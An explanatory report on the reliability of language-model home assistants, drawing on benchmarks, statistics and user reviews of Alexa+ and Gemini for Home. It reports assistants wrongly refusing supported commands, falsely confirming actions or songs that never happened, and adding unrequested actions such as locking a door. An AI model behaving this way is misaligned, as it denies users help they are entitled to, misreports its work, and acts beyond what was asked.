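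A bathroom fan doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit, and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. A company of Amazon's size should easily be able to send 30,000 typed commands to a simulated home. But as they point out, the uncertainty then lies in the simulation and in whatever judges each result.

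Kelly and colleagues' work shows how much the grader can matter. They used a language model to grade answers, and a second model judged that in about 0.3% of all runs the grader might have failed a correct or defensible answer. That rate is small for a benchmark, but it is 30 times the failure rate that a test for 1 failure in 10,000 is meant to detect. A test in a simulated home can avoid most of these grading errors by reading the lamp's state directly, but it will still miss faults that arise only with real lamps, home networks and manufacturers' servers.

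### A list of actions can run out, but language cannot

A rule-based system avoids much of this statistical work. For a home with 30 devices and six operations for each, a script can trigger all 180 entries in minutes. Because the code is deterministic, an entry that works once will work every time the system is in the same state. A programmer can also read the code and see that it treats 16 minutes and 17 minutes alike, so nobody has to try every duration.

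This applies only to what happens once the system has chosen an intent. Speech recognition and statistical intent classification always had to be tested on samples, and devices can be in too many combinations of states to test them all.

When a language model composes the action, testers can no longer test the wording separately from the operation. If the fan command has six parts and there are five ways to say each, it has 15,625 phrasings. If the model can also vary between runs, showing a failure rate below 0.1% for every phrasing takes about 47 million trials without a failure. Covering other device lists or earlier conversations would take more.

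Testers therefore try some of the phrasings and hope that the rest behave the same way. Littlewood and Strigini note that software lacks the continuity of a bridge, where a test at the maximum load also tells an engineer about lighter loads. Language models lack it too. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four with the same logic and slightly different details. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. Rephrasing a failed command therefore has a good chance of working, but a developer who has tested three phrasings can't assume that the fourth will work.

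### An update restarts the count

Test results apply only to the version tested. Zhao notes that a change in the software, its configuration or its surroundings can invalidate a claim about reliability. A programmer who edits one entry in a rule-based system usually needs to retest only that entry and whatever shares its code. Retraining a language model can change its response to any sentence, so strictly speaking, the 30,000 trials have to be repeated.

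Newer models are usually better on average, but not at everything. In Li and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 65.4% of the tasks, while the later GPT-6 Astra completed 58.3%. The newer model was 16 percentage points worse on car insurance tasks and 2 points better on IT and staff support at a consulting firm. A developer who switched because of the newer model's reputation would have broken tasks that used to work.

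Typed commands in a simulation run fast enough to retest every release. Real devices are slower. At one command every ten seconds, 30,000 commands occupy a test bench for three and a half days, and every correction after a failure requires another run. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that in ordinary software too, a correction can introduce a new fault of any size, and only a long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't.

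Evidence about an old version is still useful if the new version behaves much like it. But Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that there was no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and a household has even less information to judge by. After 200 mornings on which the fan came on, the family has good reason to trust the command. If the company then replaces the model overnight without telling them, they will trust the command just as much, even though they have no evidence about the new model.

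## Benchmark tests of language models on household commands

Researchers usually test language models on household commands in a simulated home, where software replaces the lamps, locks and heaters. In these tests, the best models of 2026 carry out most plain, single commands. They do much worse when a request combines several actions, sets a schedule or leaves something unsaid.

### Impossible requests in 2025

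A rule-based system rejects any command that is not on its list, but a language model has to identify impossible requests, such as one to turn on a fan in a bathroom that has none. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HomeBench*, using 100 simulated homes, each with 12 rooms and at least 47 devices. They wrote device commands, some for devices or operations that the home lacked, and used GPT-3.5 to turn them into more than 170,000 requests in ordinary English. Each model was given the state and available operations of every device in the home and had to write the correct call, or an error marker if the request was impossible. A request with several parts counted as a success only if every part was right.

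The table shows success rates for two OpenAI models. "With examples" means that the input also contained four solved requests.

| Request | Number tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | o3-mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, possible | 6,187 | 46.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| One action, impossible | 6,765 | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Several actions, all possible | 245 | 13.9% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
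| Several actions, all impossible | 97 | 0% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Several actions, mixed | 4,072 | 2.1% | 23.4% | 38.5% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. Their errors are still useful for interpreting newer tests because they show how much a score can depend on the test itself. About a third of GPT-4o's errors were format mismatches, such as quotation marks around a setting that should have had none. Another 28% were refusals of requests that were possible. In one case, GPT-4o treated a bedroom light as unusable because it was switched off.

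The 0% suggests that GPT-4o never noticed when every part of a request was impossible, but a second measure points to a different explanation. The F1 score gives partial credit. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's operations that were correct, with recall (R), the share of the required operations that the model wrote:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a request has two impossible parts and the model writes the error marker only once, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 67%, but the request still counts as a failure. GPT-4o's F1 on these requests was 55%, so it probably recognised many of them but reported them in the wrong form. When given four examples to copy, it got 60 of the 97 right.

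A test with only possible requests would have hidden a large difference between models. Meta's small Llama 3 8B did about as well as GPT-4o on possible single actions, at 47.1%, but it recognised only 0.6% of the impossible ones. In a real home, it would have tried to operate something in response to almost every impossible request.

### Actions that nobody requested

F1 combines the actions a model omits and the actions it adds into one score, though the two affect a household quite differently. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately. The excessive control rate is the share of tasks in which the system issued at least one command missing from the reference answer. The insufficient control rate is the share in which it omitted at least one required command. A single task can count towards both.

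The IoTGPT paper compared its system with two earlier ones, Sasha and SAGE, on 97 tasks in a virtual home with 26 devices. Each system ran with four models, and the results are averages over three runs. Sasha, which handles a request in a single pass, completed 49.5% of the tasks with GPT-4o and often left out commands. SAGE plans its steps afresh for each request and took up to 151 seconds. IoTGPT splits a request into subtasks and then writes the device commands for each. It completed up to 83.5% of the tasks on a first attempt, but between 8% and 22% of tasks included something extra, depending on the model.

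One task was "If there's no one at home, save energy." IoTGPT turned off the appliances, as the reference answer required, but also added a command to lock the door. Yu and colleagues point out that some users might want the door locked. Locking an empty house is often sensible, but it saves no energy and could shut out someone who left without a key.

IoTGPT's success rate fell with more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the extra subtasks that these models inferred from the context. The result supports Riedl's remark that language models "overthink" plain requests, although IoTGPT encourages such additions by asking the model to propose plausible subtasks. The experiment also left out a step from normal use, in which a person reviews the proposal before anything runs.

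IoTGPT stores the commands it generates. When the same tasks were repeated in different words, it could reuse those commands instead of querying the model again, and its success rate rose by up to 18%.

### Single commands and schedules in mid-2026

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, scores device control in a simulated home. The simulator carries out the model's calls, and a script then compares the final state of the devices with the intended one. Devices that the request did not concern must be unchanged, so locking a door without being asked would count as a failure. GPT-5 wrote the requests for the 1,100 tasks, and people reviewed them.

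The benchmark tested thirteen models in two settings. In direct reasoning, the model reads a full description of the home and writes its whole answer at once, without feedback on whether its commands worked. In the interactive setting, the model starts with only a list of rooms and devices. It uses tools to look up their states and operations, and it sees the result of each command before it issues the next. This setting is closer to the loop of tool calls in Home Assistant.

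On single explicit commands, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 95.3% of the time with direct reasoning and 94.0% in the interactive setting, where GPT-5.4 also scored 94.0%. With direct reasoning, Gemini failed seven of the 150 tasks. At that rate, a household giving 20 commands a day would see about one failure daily. But some of the tasks were harder than a typical morning command because they used slang or imitated a speaker who changes their mind mid-sentence.

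Automations were much harder. The highest score was 70.7%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro with direct reasoning. One request was to turn off the light and fan in the foyer and set the volume of a smart screen whenever the kitchen had been still for fifteen minutes. The model had to choose the right sensor, convert fifteen minutes to 900 seconds, and attach the correct settings for each device. In another task, a model looked up several presence sensors, asked for confirmation because only some were available, and never created the rule. A mistake in an automation is also harder for a household to notice than a lamp failing to turn on, because the automation isn't supposed to run until later.

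Letting the model look things up helped with some requests and hurt with others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.3% to 91.3% on ambiguous requests, but GPT-5.4 fell from 65.3% to 49.3% on automations. One model, asked to prepare a reception room for guests, used so many of its ten permitted calls to inspect lights that it ran out after adjusting only one light and never got to the air conditioning or the music.

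Models also have to judge when to ask for clarification. With direct reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 33 times when it should have acted, and acted 32 times when it should have asked. Telling a model to ask more often might therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

Performance also depended on the size of the home, as these results from the interactive setting show:

| Devices in the home | Gemini 3.1 Pro: single commands | Gemini 3.1 Pro: several devices | Gemini 3.1 Pro: automations | Gemini 3.1 Pro: all tasks | Qwen3.5-4B: all tasks |
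|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 on average | 96.0% | 95.2% | 69.3% | 90.2% | 65.8% |
| 35 on average | 91.1% | 73.3% | 60.0% | 81.2% | 48.8% |
| 135 | 93.3% | 74.0% | 56.7% | 78.6% | 44.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro handled single commands almost as well in the largest home as in the smallest ones, but its score on requests involving several devices dropped by more than 20 percentage points. A request like "Turn off the lights in every empty room" requires the model to check many more sensors in a large house than in a small flat, without changing the lights in occupied rooms. All the tasks in the largest category used the same 135-device home, so some of the drop may come from the peculiarities of that home.

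### Results with late-2026 models

*SynthDCB* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 22 models on 2,560 tasks in simulated homes, cars and phones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest on the home tasks, at 86.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 81.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.2%. The tasks involve much more than switching things on. For example, a model might have to cool a bedroom to a given temperature by ten o'clock, which depends on how fast the simulated room cools. Stronger models handled individual device operations reliably and failed mainly at understanding complex requests and coordinating their parts.

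Impossible requests are no longer the obvious weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly reported 92.4% of them. When only part of a request was impossible, a model had to do the rest and report the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this 96.0% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Terra 99.0%. The best model in HomeBench had scored 38.5% on mixed requests, but the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

GPT-6 Astra lost many of its points on questions that asked for a list, where it scored 4.3%, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In 129 of its 132 failed attempts, Astra gave the correct list but also submitted the answer to an intermediate lookup. The scoring software expected one answer, so it marked these attempts wrong. The extra answer would hardly bother most households, but it resembles the extra actions that Yu and colleagues found.

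Models small enough to run on a device in the home did far worse. The small MiniCPM5 and Gemma 4 models completed between 1.6% and 8.7% of all tasks. They also had a tighter limit on output, since Zhu and colleagues allowed locally run models 1,024 tokens per response and the others 16,384. Qwen3.5-4B completed 35.4% of the home tasks, but 56.5% of the tasks in the interactive setting of *SMH-Bench*.

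Zhu and colleagues also gave nine models the same 314 tasks in eight styles of wording. Direct commands, such as "Set the bedroom lamp's brightness to 20%", worked best on average. Astra's success rate was 36 percentage points lower on vague requests, such as "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer", than on commands written from a template. Some of that loss comes from the scoring, which still required the original setting, although nobody could reliably infer 20% from "a little dimmer".

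Another October paper, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), tested six newer models on 250 of HomeBench's mixed requests, the hardest part of the benchmark. GPT-5 mini had an F1 score of 86.2%. Grok 4.1 scored 86.3%, and 89.9% after software optimised its instructions. In the original test, GPT-4o scored 28.4% without examples.

Better models explain only part of this increase. DeepSeek-R1's F1 without examples rose from 23.2% in the first test to 79.0% in the second. The way the researchers presented the task must account for much of that difference. With four examples, o3-mini had already reached 85.6% in 2025, about the same as the newer models.

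A model with an F1 that high can also fail on many requests, because every operation in a request has to be right for the request to succeed. The mixed requests contained 6.2 operations on average. If each operation independently had an 85.6% chance of being right, about 38% of the requests would succeed, which is close to o3-mini's actual rate of 38.5%. By the same rough calculation, about half of the requests would succeed at an F1 of 89.9%.

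Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also tested language models on 25 possible smart-home failures, such as a cloud outage or an automation that stops halfway. No model reached an F1 of 50%. Because there were so few cases, the margins of error were mostly 8 to 10 percentage points, too wide to rank the models.

### The missing comparison with the old assistants

None of these tests gave the same requests to the old Alexa or Google Assistant, so a score of 95% on single commands could be better or worse than theirs. The result of such a comparison would depend on the mix of phrases in the test, because rule-based assistants rely on familiar phrasing.

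One study, *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025), compared a rule-based system with a model-assisted version of the same system, but not for household devices. The system was a chatbot that plays a bullied child so that new helpline counsellors can practise. The original version matched each message to a list of intents and picked a prepared reply. In the new version, rules still governed the child's beliefs and goals, but a small language model, Llama 3.2, recognised the intents, worded the replies and answered messages that matched no intent.

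Each of 37 people talked to both the rule-based version and the language-model version for 15 minutes, and 26 preferred the one with the language model. On a scale from −3 to 3, their attitude towards the language-model version averaged 0.86, compared with 0.13 for the rule-based one. The evidence that they found the language-model version more engaging was weak. The researchers had slowed the rule-based version to match the other's delay of 15 to 25 seconds, which removed the speed advantage that rules would normally have.

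The study measured what people thought of the conversation, and the chatbot had no commands to carry out. A small side test came closer to measuring accuracy: the language model recognised all 14 intents in 12 sample messages, and the rules recognised 12 of them. That difference is too small to be conclusive, although it fits the general view that language models handle unexpected wording better. People could easily prefer a new home assistant for its conversation, whether or not it carries out commands more reliably.

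### Speech, wording and repetition

Most of the tests also skip speech recognition and give the model typed text. *SMH-Bench* includes slips of the tongue, as in "no, wait, the living-room sensor", but typed text cannot test the effect of recognition errors, such as "fan" transcribed as "van". *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared five other smart-home benchmarks and found that only one used spoken requests. Its own test has 1,360 scenes with synthesised speech and 272 that five people acted out in real rooms.

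When the speaker named the device, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it 95.3% of the time and fulfilled the request 81.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% and 82.1% for people who took the same test. The model fell further behind when it had to work out more from the scene. If the speaker said "my room", for instance, it had to recognise who was talking. It fulfilled 57.3% of these requests, while people fulfilled 80.4%. A language model wrote the speakers' lines, even in the acted scenes.

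Test requests written from a device command tend to contain exactly the information the command needs, which real requests often don't. *Trail* (2026) has since extended HomeBench into three datasets with more natural wording, but that alone does not make the mix of requests realistic. In HomeBench's test set, 63% of requests contain something impossible, so by Zhao's distinction it is a test for finding faults, not for estimating how often users will see them.

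We also learn little about consistency from these tests. Yu and colleagues averaged three runs. Zhu and colleagues ran most models three times on each task but ran the top scorer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, only once. Averages do not show whether the failures repeat. The tests also often include few plain commands. *AdaHome* (2026), for example, reports 86.7% success on 30 direct commands. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on the 150 single commands in *SMH-Bench* would show only that the failure rate was below 2%.

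### Devices that always respond

Simulated devices carry out commands immediately, which Li, Guo and colleagues count as an advantage because testers do not have to wait for real machines. But the simulation also leaves out network and server faults, so a model that passes might still mishandle an error message that the simulator never produces.

Benchmarks can also fail to record false confirmations. For device control, *SMH-Bench* checks the state of the home but not the assistant's closing sentence. If a lamp stays off after a command to turn it on, the task fails whether the assistant admits the problem or says the lamp is on.

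Zhu and colleagues warn that their scores do not show that the models are ready to control real devices, particularly locks, heating and vehicles. They call for separate safety tests, limits on permissions, human oversight and a way to undo actions before anyone connects the models to such devices.

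## What happened when home assistants were rebuilt

Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a senior reviewer at The Verge, used to tell the old Alexa to "turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes", and the fan ran for 15 minutes. In September 2025, Tuohy reported in *Alexa Plus is smarter — but it’s not yet smart enough* that a dozen attempts at the same command with Alexa+ produced no consistent response. Sometimes Alexa+ replied that it had to create a routine, which is a stored sequence of actions, and then did not run it. At other times it answered "Sure", turned the fan on and never turned it off.

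This user report is more informative than most because only the assistant changed, while the house, the fan and the spoken command stayed the same, but the cause is still unclear. A model that has to plan the switch-off may leave it out, but Tuohy also suspected gaps in the API through which Alexa+ controls the fan.

### Commands ignored or refused

Basic commands failed in other homes too. 9to5Mac reported that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, tried Alexa+ during its limited preview and found it too buggy and unreliable to recommend. It failed, for example, to cancel an alarm. Engadget's *Alexa+ preview* describes an assistant that could handle fairly complex requests the old one couldn't, but didn't complete every task.

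A year later the complaints were much the same. In summer 2026 the technology reviewer David Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, and it got about half of them right. For example, it could tell him the temperature of a room but could not change his thermostat setting.

Google's new assistant, Gemini for Home, had trouble with requests that contained two commands, even though language models are supposed to be good at understanding long sentences. The old Google Assistant had long accepted two or three instructions joined by "and". Android Authority's *I upgraded to Gemini for Google Home, but I almost regret it*, from early 2026, found that Gemini for Home carried out such requests correctly about half the time. When asked to turn off a light and give the weather forecast, it refused to give the forecast. When asked for the weather and any active timers, it gave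 the forecast but refused to look for timers.

Gemini also refused some single commands it could carry out. Android Authority's *Months after the promised change, Google Home is as unreliable* (2026) mentions users who had to answer "yes, you can" before a command went through. This points to the model as the cause more directly than most complaints do, because if the lights turn on after the user insists, the lights and their connection were probably working all along. However, a second attempt can also succeed because a temporary fault has cleared.

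Google has acknowledged these refusals. In its *What's new in Google Home* release notes for 27 May 2026, it reported fewer cases in which Gemini wrongly tells people that it can't do something it does support, for example switching lights or starting music (Google, 2026).

### The wrong device, hour or song

Release notes make good evidence of past faults, since a company has no reason to announce a repair to something that worked. Google's notes for 2 March 2026 list several repairs to the way Gemini for Home picked devices:

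- For people with more than one home, "turn off all lights" now applies only to the home they are in. Before the repair, the command could presumably reach lights in another house.
- "Turn off the kitchen" now affects only lights.
- A general command for a room no longer includes devices that the owner never assigned to any room.
- A lamp that its owner has named "Table Glow" now counts as a light, because the software looks at the manufacturer's data as well as the name.

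All of these are mistakes in matching words to the device registry. The solution for "Table Glow" was to use a field the manufacturer had already filled in, a kind of lookup that fixed code does well.

In other mistakes, the assistant got a value wrong rather than a device. On 5 May, Google said it had fixed cases where Gemini mixed up AM and PM when setting an alarm. Checking the format of the tool call would not catch such a mistake. In April, Google said it had tuned its models to reduce "incorrect artist" errors in music. It also fixed cases where Gemini wrongly told users that a list or note did not exist.

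### Waiting for a reply

Some requests to Alexa+ took up to 15 seconds in Tuohy's September test, and she waited more than 10 seconds for the weather or a song. Lights and thermostats responded fast enough, which she attributed to local connections that bypass the internet. In Android Authority's early test of Gemini for Home, waits were slightly longer than with the old Assistant, usually a couple of seconds.

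Google has since announced repeated speed improvements. In March 2026 it said that Gemini would respond to everyday commands such as "Turn on the lights" up to 40% faster, and in April it promised that lights and plugs would respond up to 1.5 seconds faster. Some of those commands must therefore have been taking more than 1.5 seconds. Both figures describe the best case. Google gave no average and no comparison with the old Assistant, so the figures don't show whether Gemini is now as fast.

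A delay can also cause other failures. Google said in its notes for 11 May that faster alarms and timers would reduce "the need to repeat yourself". Someone who hears nothing for several seconds may well repeat the command, and the assistant may then set two timers.

### Missing features and lost context

Gemini for Home launched without Continued Conversation, a free Google Assistant feature that kept the microphone open for a few seconds so that people could ask a follow-up question without repeating "Hey Google". Android Authority's reviewer had used it for close to a decade. The nearest substitute, Gemini Live, required a subscription of $10 a month. Google restored Continued Conversation on 21 April 2026, nearly six months after early access began, and made it available in every supported language instead of only US English.

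Alarms also had problems. The notes for 17 March 2026 list setting a recurring alarm ("Wake me up on weekdays at 7 AM") and snoozing an alarm as "Fixed". Apple Music returned to Google's speakers in late May, after what Google described as joint work with Apple.

A company that rebuilds a product has to reconnect every feature of the old one, and users notice the ones it hasn't reconnected yet. The same would have happened if Google had replaced one rule-based system with another, so randomness in a language model doesn't explain any of this.

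Lost context is more closely tied to the model, because a language model has to work out from the conversation what "it" or "how about now?" refers to. When Pogue was ordering food, for example, Alexa+ told him a Thai restaurant was available on both Grubhub and Uber Eats and asked which he preferred. He repeatedly chose Grubhub, and each time Alexa+ told him the restaurant was available on both.

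Google has repeatedly worked on follow-ups. In an entry for 24 November 2025, it reported more reliable responses to follow-up questions. In April 2026 it improved Gemini's ability to tell a new command from a follow-up. In the July notes, reprinted in Droid Life's *Gemini for Home gets better sports updates* (2026), Google promised that back-to-back commands would be more reliable and that Gemini would stop asking for voice verification mid-conversation. Even so, in autumn 2026, users who turned off the living room lights and then asked Gemini to turn them back on could find that it had lost track of which lights they meant.

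### Confirmations of things that never happened

Alexa+ gave Pogue several false confirmations, most of them about music. He asked for a playlist of Broadway opening numbers and got assorted songs from *Sweeney Todd* and *Les Misérables*. When he objected, Alexa+ said it had created a new playlist of actual opening numbers, then played the finale of *Company*. Pogue later worked out that Alexa+ can create playlists only on Amazon Music, but he was using Spotify.

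Pogue's requests for the Dave Brubeck recording "Take Five" also failed. Alexa+ played other musicians twice, each time as if it had found the right piece, and then played nothing but said that the song should be playing. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that Alexa+ had listed his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for particular songs. When he removed the account and added it again, the requests worked. The same fault had caused all the different replies, and none of them mentioned it. An error message written by a programmer, such as "this needs a paid account", would have spared him the troubleshooting.

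In September 2026 the problem appeared on smartwatches. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) described complaints on Reddit from dozens of people with Google, Samsung and OnePlus watches. They had asked Gemini on their watches to operate lights, air conditioning or a vacuum cleaner. Gemini told them it had done so, but nothing had happened.

The same commands worked from a phone or a speaker, and the Google Home app worked on the watch, so the devices were fine and the fault probably lay between the watch's version of Gemini and the home. Any assistant can lose a connection, but the confirmation made this failure worse, because a person who has just left the house and told a watch to turn off the air conditioning has no reason to check.

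### Google's repairs in autumn 2026

The watches were part of several months of repairs. In August, Google updated how Gemini for Home handles Spotify, lighting and broadcast messages. *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (Morgan, 2026) notes that people still weren't happy. TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* describes users who wanted Google to deal with "missing and broken features" first.

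By 18 September, Google said it had fixed the watches. That day, *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reported a new problem in cars. A driver who had for months turned on the air conditioning at home from the car was now told that Gemini "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving". One user found that the same commands still worked in the Gemini app. Horne could not establish whether this was a fault or a deliberate change, and the two look the same to a driver.

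At the end of October, Google released a large set of repairs for an assistant that had "been struggling recently" (Diaz, 2026, *Gemini acting funny?*). The repairs addressed confused voice commands and alarms that made no sound (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*). Google released another set on 12 November. Gemini would now refuse fewer complex commands, and if several devices matched a request, it could ask which one the user meant instead of guessing. Google also fixed rare cases in which Gemini did not set a sleep timer.

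Five days later, users were getting the wrong music from Gemini for Home. In *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests*, Steele (2026) described a user who asked for the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" and got an album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine". Another user asked for Lana Del Rey and got a song with her name in the title, then specified the artist and still got a song by someone else. A household that had set particular songs as alarms woke up to the wrong ones. Gemini seemed to be matching a few words of each request against titles and ignoring the rest. Most of the complaints came within 24 hours, which suggests something had changed on Google's servers, though one user had reported similar trouble almost a month before.

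On 25 November, Keverenge reported that Google had fixed the follow-up command for the living room lights, in addition to the faster responses to common commands. Gemini should also no longer respond that nothing is playing when someone asks it to stop the music.

Put side by side, the notes and reports show Google returning to the same areas:

| Area | Earlier repair | What came later |
|---|---|---|
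| Music requests | April 2026: fewer wrong artists | August: another update. November: wrong songs and artists |
| Follow-up requests | November 2025: more reliable responses | April, July and November 2026: further repairs |
| Mistaken refusals | May 2026: fewer of them | November: fewer again, for complex commands |
| Alarms and timers | March 2026: recurring alarms and snooze | May: AM and PM. October: silent alarms. November: sleep timers |
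| Speed of common commands | March 2026: up to 40% faster | April, May and November: faster again |

This is consistent with how hard it is to confirm a repair to a language model, but it doesn't prove that old faults came back, because "music requests" covers many possible faults. Google also replaced the model itself in May, moving Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1.

The notes are limited as evidence. In most of them, Google promises that something will happen less often without saying how often it happened before. Google also warns that it produces the notes "with the help of Gemini" and that they may need corrections. Gemini did not cause all of the faults. In its notes for 28 April, Google says that hidden connection errors often cause "offline" messages and slow responses, and announces a web page where device makers can monitor their own connections.

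Google's long list of fixes doesn't show that Gemini for Home is less reliable than Alexa+, because a company that publishes its fixes every two weeks will look less reliable than one that doesn't announce them.

### Google Assistant was already getting worse

Google Assistant was already getting worse before Gemini for Home replaced it. Android Authority's *Google Assistant ruined my smart home setup — but Gemini just saved it* (2026) recalls that Google removed 28 features from Assistant in early 2024 and another seven in March 2025. The reviewer minded those less than the losses that Google never announced. Requests that had worked a few weeks earlier suddenly failed, and Google's speakers and displays sometimes ignored commands and automations or didn't answer. Assistant used to read recipes aloud step by step, but it began returning lists of web results instead.

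In July 2025, three months before the first homes got Gemini, Android Authority asked its readers how reliable Google Home was. More than 10,000 voted, and seven in ten reported frequent problems.

This makes it easy to blame Gemini for the old Assistant's failures. An Android Authority article from February 2026 called Google Home as unreliable as ever. "Turn off all the lights" left one or two on, a request for an event "for tomorrow noon" sometimes produced an event named "tomorrow noon", and Baileys went on the shopping list as "babies". The writer lives in France and speaks English to the speakers, which at that point had received only Gemini's voice, while the answers still came from the old Assistant.

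Some users suspect that Google weakened Assistant on purpose to make Gemini look better. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, found several people on Reddit who agreed. Google did remove features. It presented the 2024 cuts as a way to focus on quality and reliability, but Steele writes that the 2025 cuts were aimed squarely at moving devices to Gemini. The cuts are evidence that Google was phasing out Assistant, but they don't show that anyone tampered with the remaining commands. Neglect would explain those commands' failures just as well.

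Assistant's decline weakens a simple before-and-after comparison in two ways. First, a command built on fixed rules can still stop working, because the servers, the device makers' software and the company's priorities change. Second, the result depends on whether Gemini is compared with Assistant before or after the decline. Android Authority's reviewer was delighted with Gemini after a year of a failing Assistant, but could not say whether Gemini was better than Assistant had been at its peak.

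### What the new assistants do better

That reviewer had been about to give up on Google Home. By June 2026, after eight months with Gemini, the same displays handled requests such as "Set alarms every 15 minutes between 6:00 AM and 7:00 AM". A display from 2018 could show live video from the doorbell camera, which it had never done under Assistant. Replies were still slow and varied from a short sentence one day to several paragraphs the next, but the reviewer wrote that "everything works as it should, especially for smart home control".

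Compound requests work well in several accounts, though Gemini for Home got them right only half the time in early 2026. Tuohy asked Alexa+ in one request to dim the lights, lower the thermostat by a few degrees, lock the front door, turn off the upstairs lights and set a reminder about the trash, and it did all five. In May 2026, Google extended the range of actions that people can combine.

People also no longer need the exact name of a device. Consumer Reports found that "turn on the light over the sink" worked with Alexa+ for a lamp called "kitchen sink light", and that the remark "it's really damp in the bathroom" switched on the exhaust fan. In Tuohy's house, by contrast, Alexa+ failed to carry out a request that named the bathroom fan. But that request specified 15 minutes, which requires a second action later, so the model may have interpreted the sentence equally well in both homes.

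A language model can compensate for speech recognition errors. When an old Google speaker transcribed "air fryer" as "Air France" in a question about blanching broccoli, Gemini inferred the rest of the question and gave useful advice. The same question got a completely different answer a few days later, when the speaker transcribed it correctly. Without a screen, the user could not have known that the first answer left out the air fryer.

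Pogue, who disliked almost everything else, called the calendar functions rock-solid and found it amazing to order an Uber by voice. In the December article that Digitpatrox reposted, Tuohy complained about lights, timers, music and routines but still named Alexa+ the smart-home software pick of the year.

The most reassuring finding is that, after several months with Alexa+, Tuohy had not seen it unlock doors or turn up the heating unasked. Tuohy attributes this to Amazon's use of the language model to interpret requests and pass them to deterministic software. IoTGPT's extra commands had raised some concern about unrequested actions, but the failures reported in homes are mostly omissions and mix-ups.

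Data from one house can't show that unrequested actions are rare, though. If a household gives 20 commands a day for three months and sees no unrequested actions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 600 commands. That would still allow about a dozen a year, and one of them could unlock a door, which matters far more than a dozen speakers staying silent.

### Complaints without a denominator

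Complaints on Reddit show that a fault exists, and sometimes what triggers it, but they can't show whether it affects one household in ten or one in ten thousand. They include only some of the failures, and a failure rate also requires the number of attempts. "Dozens" of watch owners reported false confirmations in September, but nobody outside Google knows how many commands people gave to their watches that week.

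Praise has the same weakness, because a positive post attracts positive replies, much as an article about a bug attracts people who have the bug. Steele's article on the change of mood begins with one Reddit user who had planned a way to go back to Assistant but ended up impressed. Others joined in, including a person with four speakers and about 20 connected devices, all working well. Another said the latest update had taken their devices "from unusable to usable". Brady Snyder, a reviewer at Android Authority, confirmed that timers and lights had become much quicker.

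Reader polls add numbers without solving this. Horne's article on the trouble in cars carried a poll on Gemini in Android Auto, with 598 votes:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Love it | 5% |
| Mostly good | 12% |
| Mixed, often frustrating | 17% |
| Too chatty and unreliable | 29% |
| Already switched back to Google Assistant | 18% |
| Haven't tried it | 20% |

Among those who had tried Gemini, about one in five was pleased and a slightly larger share had gone back to Assistant. But the people who voted were reading an article about Gemini's failures, and "too chatty and unreliable" combines two different complaints. The July 2025 survey had far more votes, and with 10,000 the random error on a figure of 70% is less than one percentage point. But if mainly annoyed people took part, more votes would not reduce the bias. Walker (2026), in *Poll*, similarly asked readers about their plans just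 after Google announced that it would shut Assistant down, when several had already commented that they did not see Gemini as an upgrade.

A home that switches to Gemini for Home can't switch back, so we can't use the share of people who switch back to measure how many found the new assistant worse in daily use. The switch has been voluntary so far, as Schenck notes, so early users were people willing to try something new. Those who join later, before the August 2027 deadline, may be less forgiving.

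Reviewers give more careful accounts, but they don't live in typical homes. Tuohy tests smart-home products for a living and owns a voice-controlled coffee machine. Pogue tested a new Echo Show lent by Amazon, and connected thermostats, doorbell cameras, speakers, a television and several accounts to it for the test. New connections fail in ways that established ones don't, as happened with his Spotify account. *SMH-Bench* also found that requests involving several devices are harder to handle in large homes.

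Pogue took many of his 135 tasks from Amazon's own page of more than 50 things to try, which advertises podcasts made to order and personalised songs. Failures on those tasks are a fair criticism of the advertisement, but they are weak evidence of how often Alexa+ turns on a lamp when asked. His score of about half would put the true success rate between 42% and 58% only if the tasks were a random sample of what people ask for.

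Amazon told Pogue that his account did "not reflect the experience most customers are having", and that customers were using Alexa+ more and giving increasingly positive feedback, but it offered no numbers. The figures Amazon has given elsewhere, such as Rausch's on smart-home use, measure something else. According to Siegler, Amazon said in 2025 that more than a million people had access to Alexa+.

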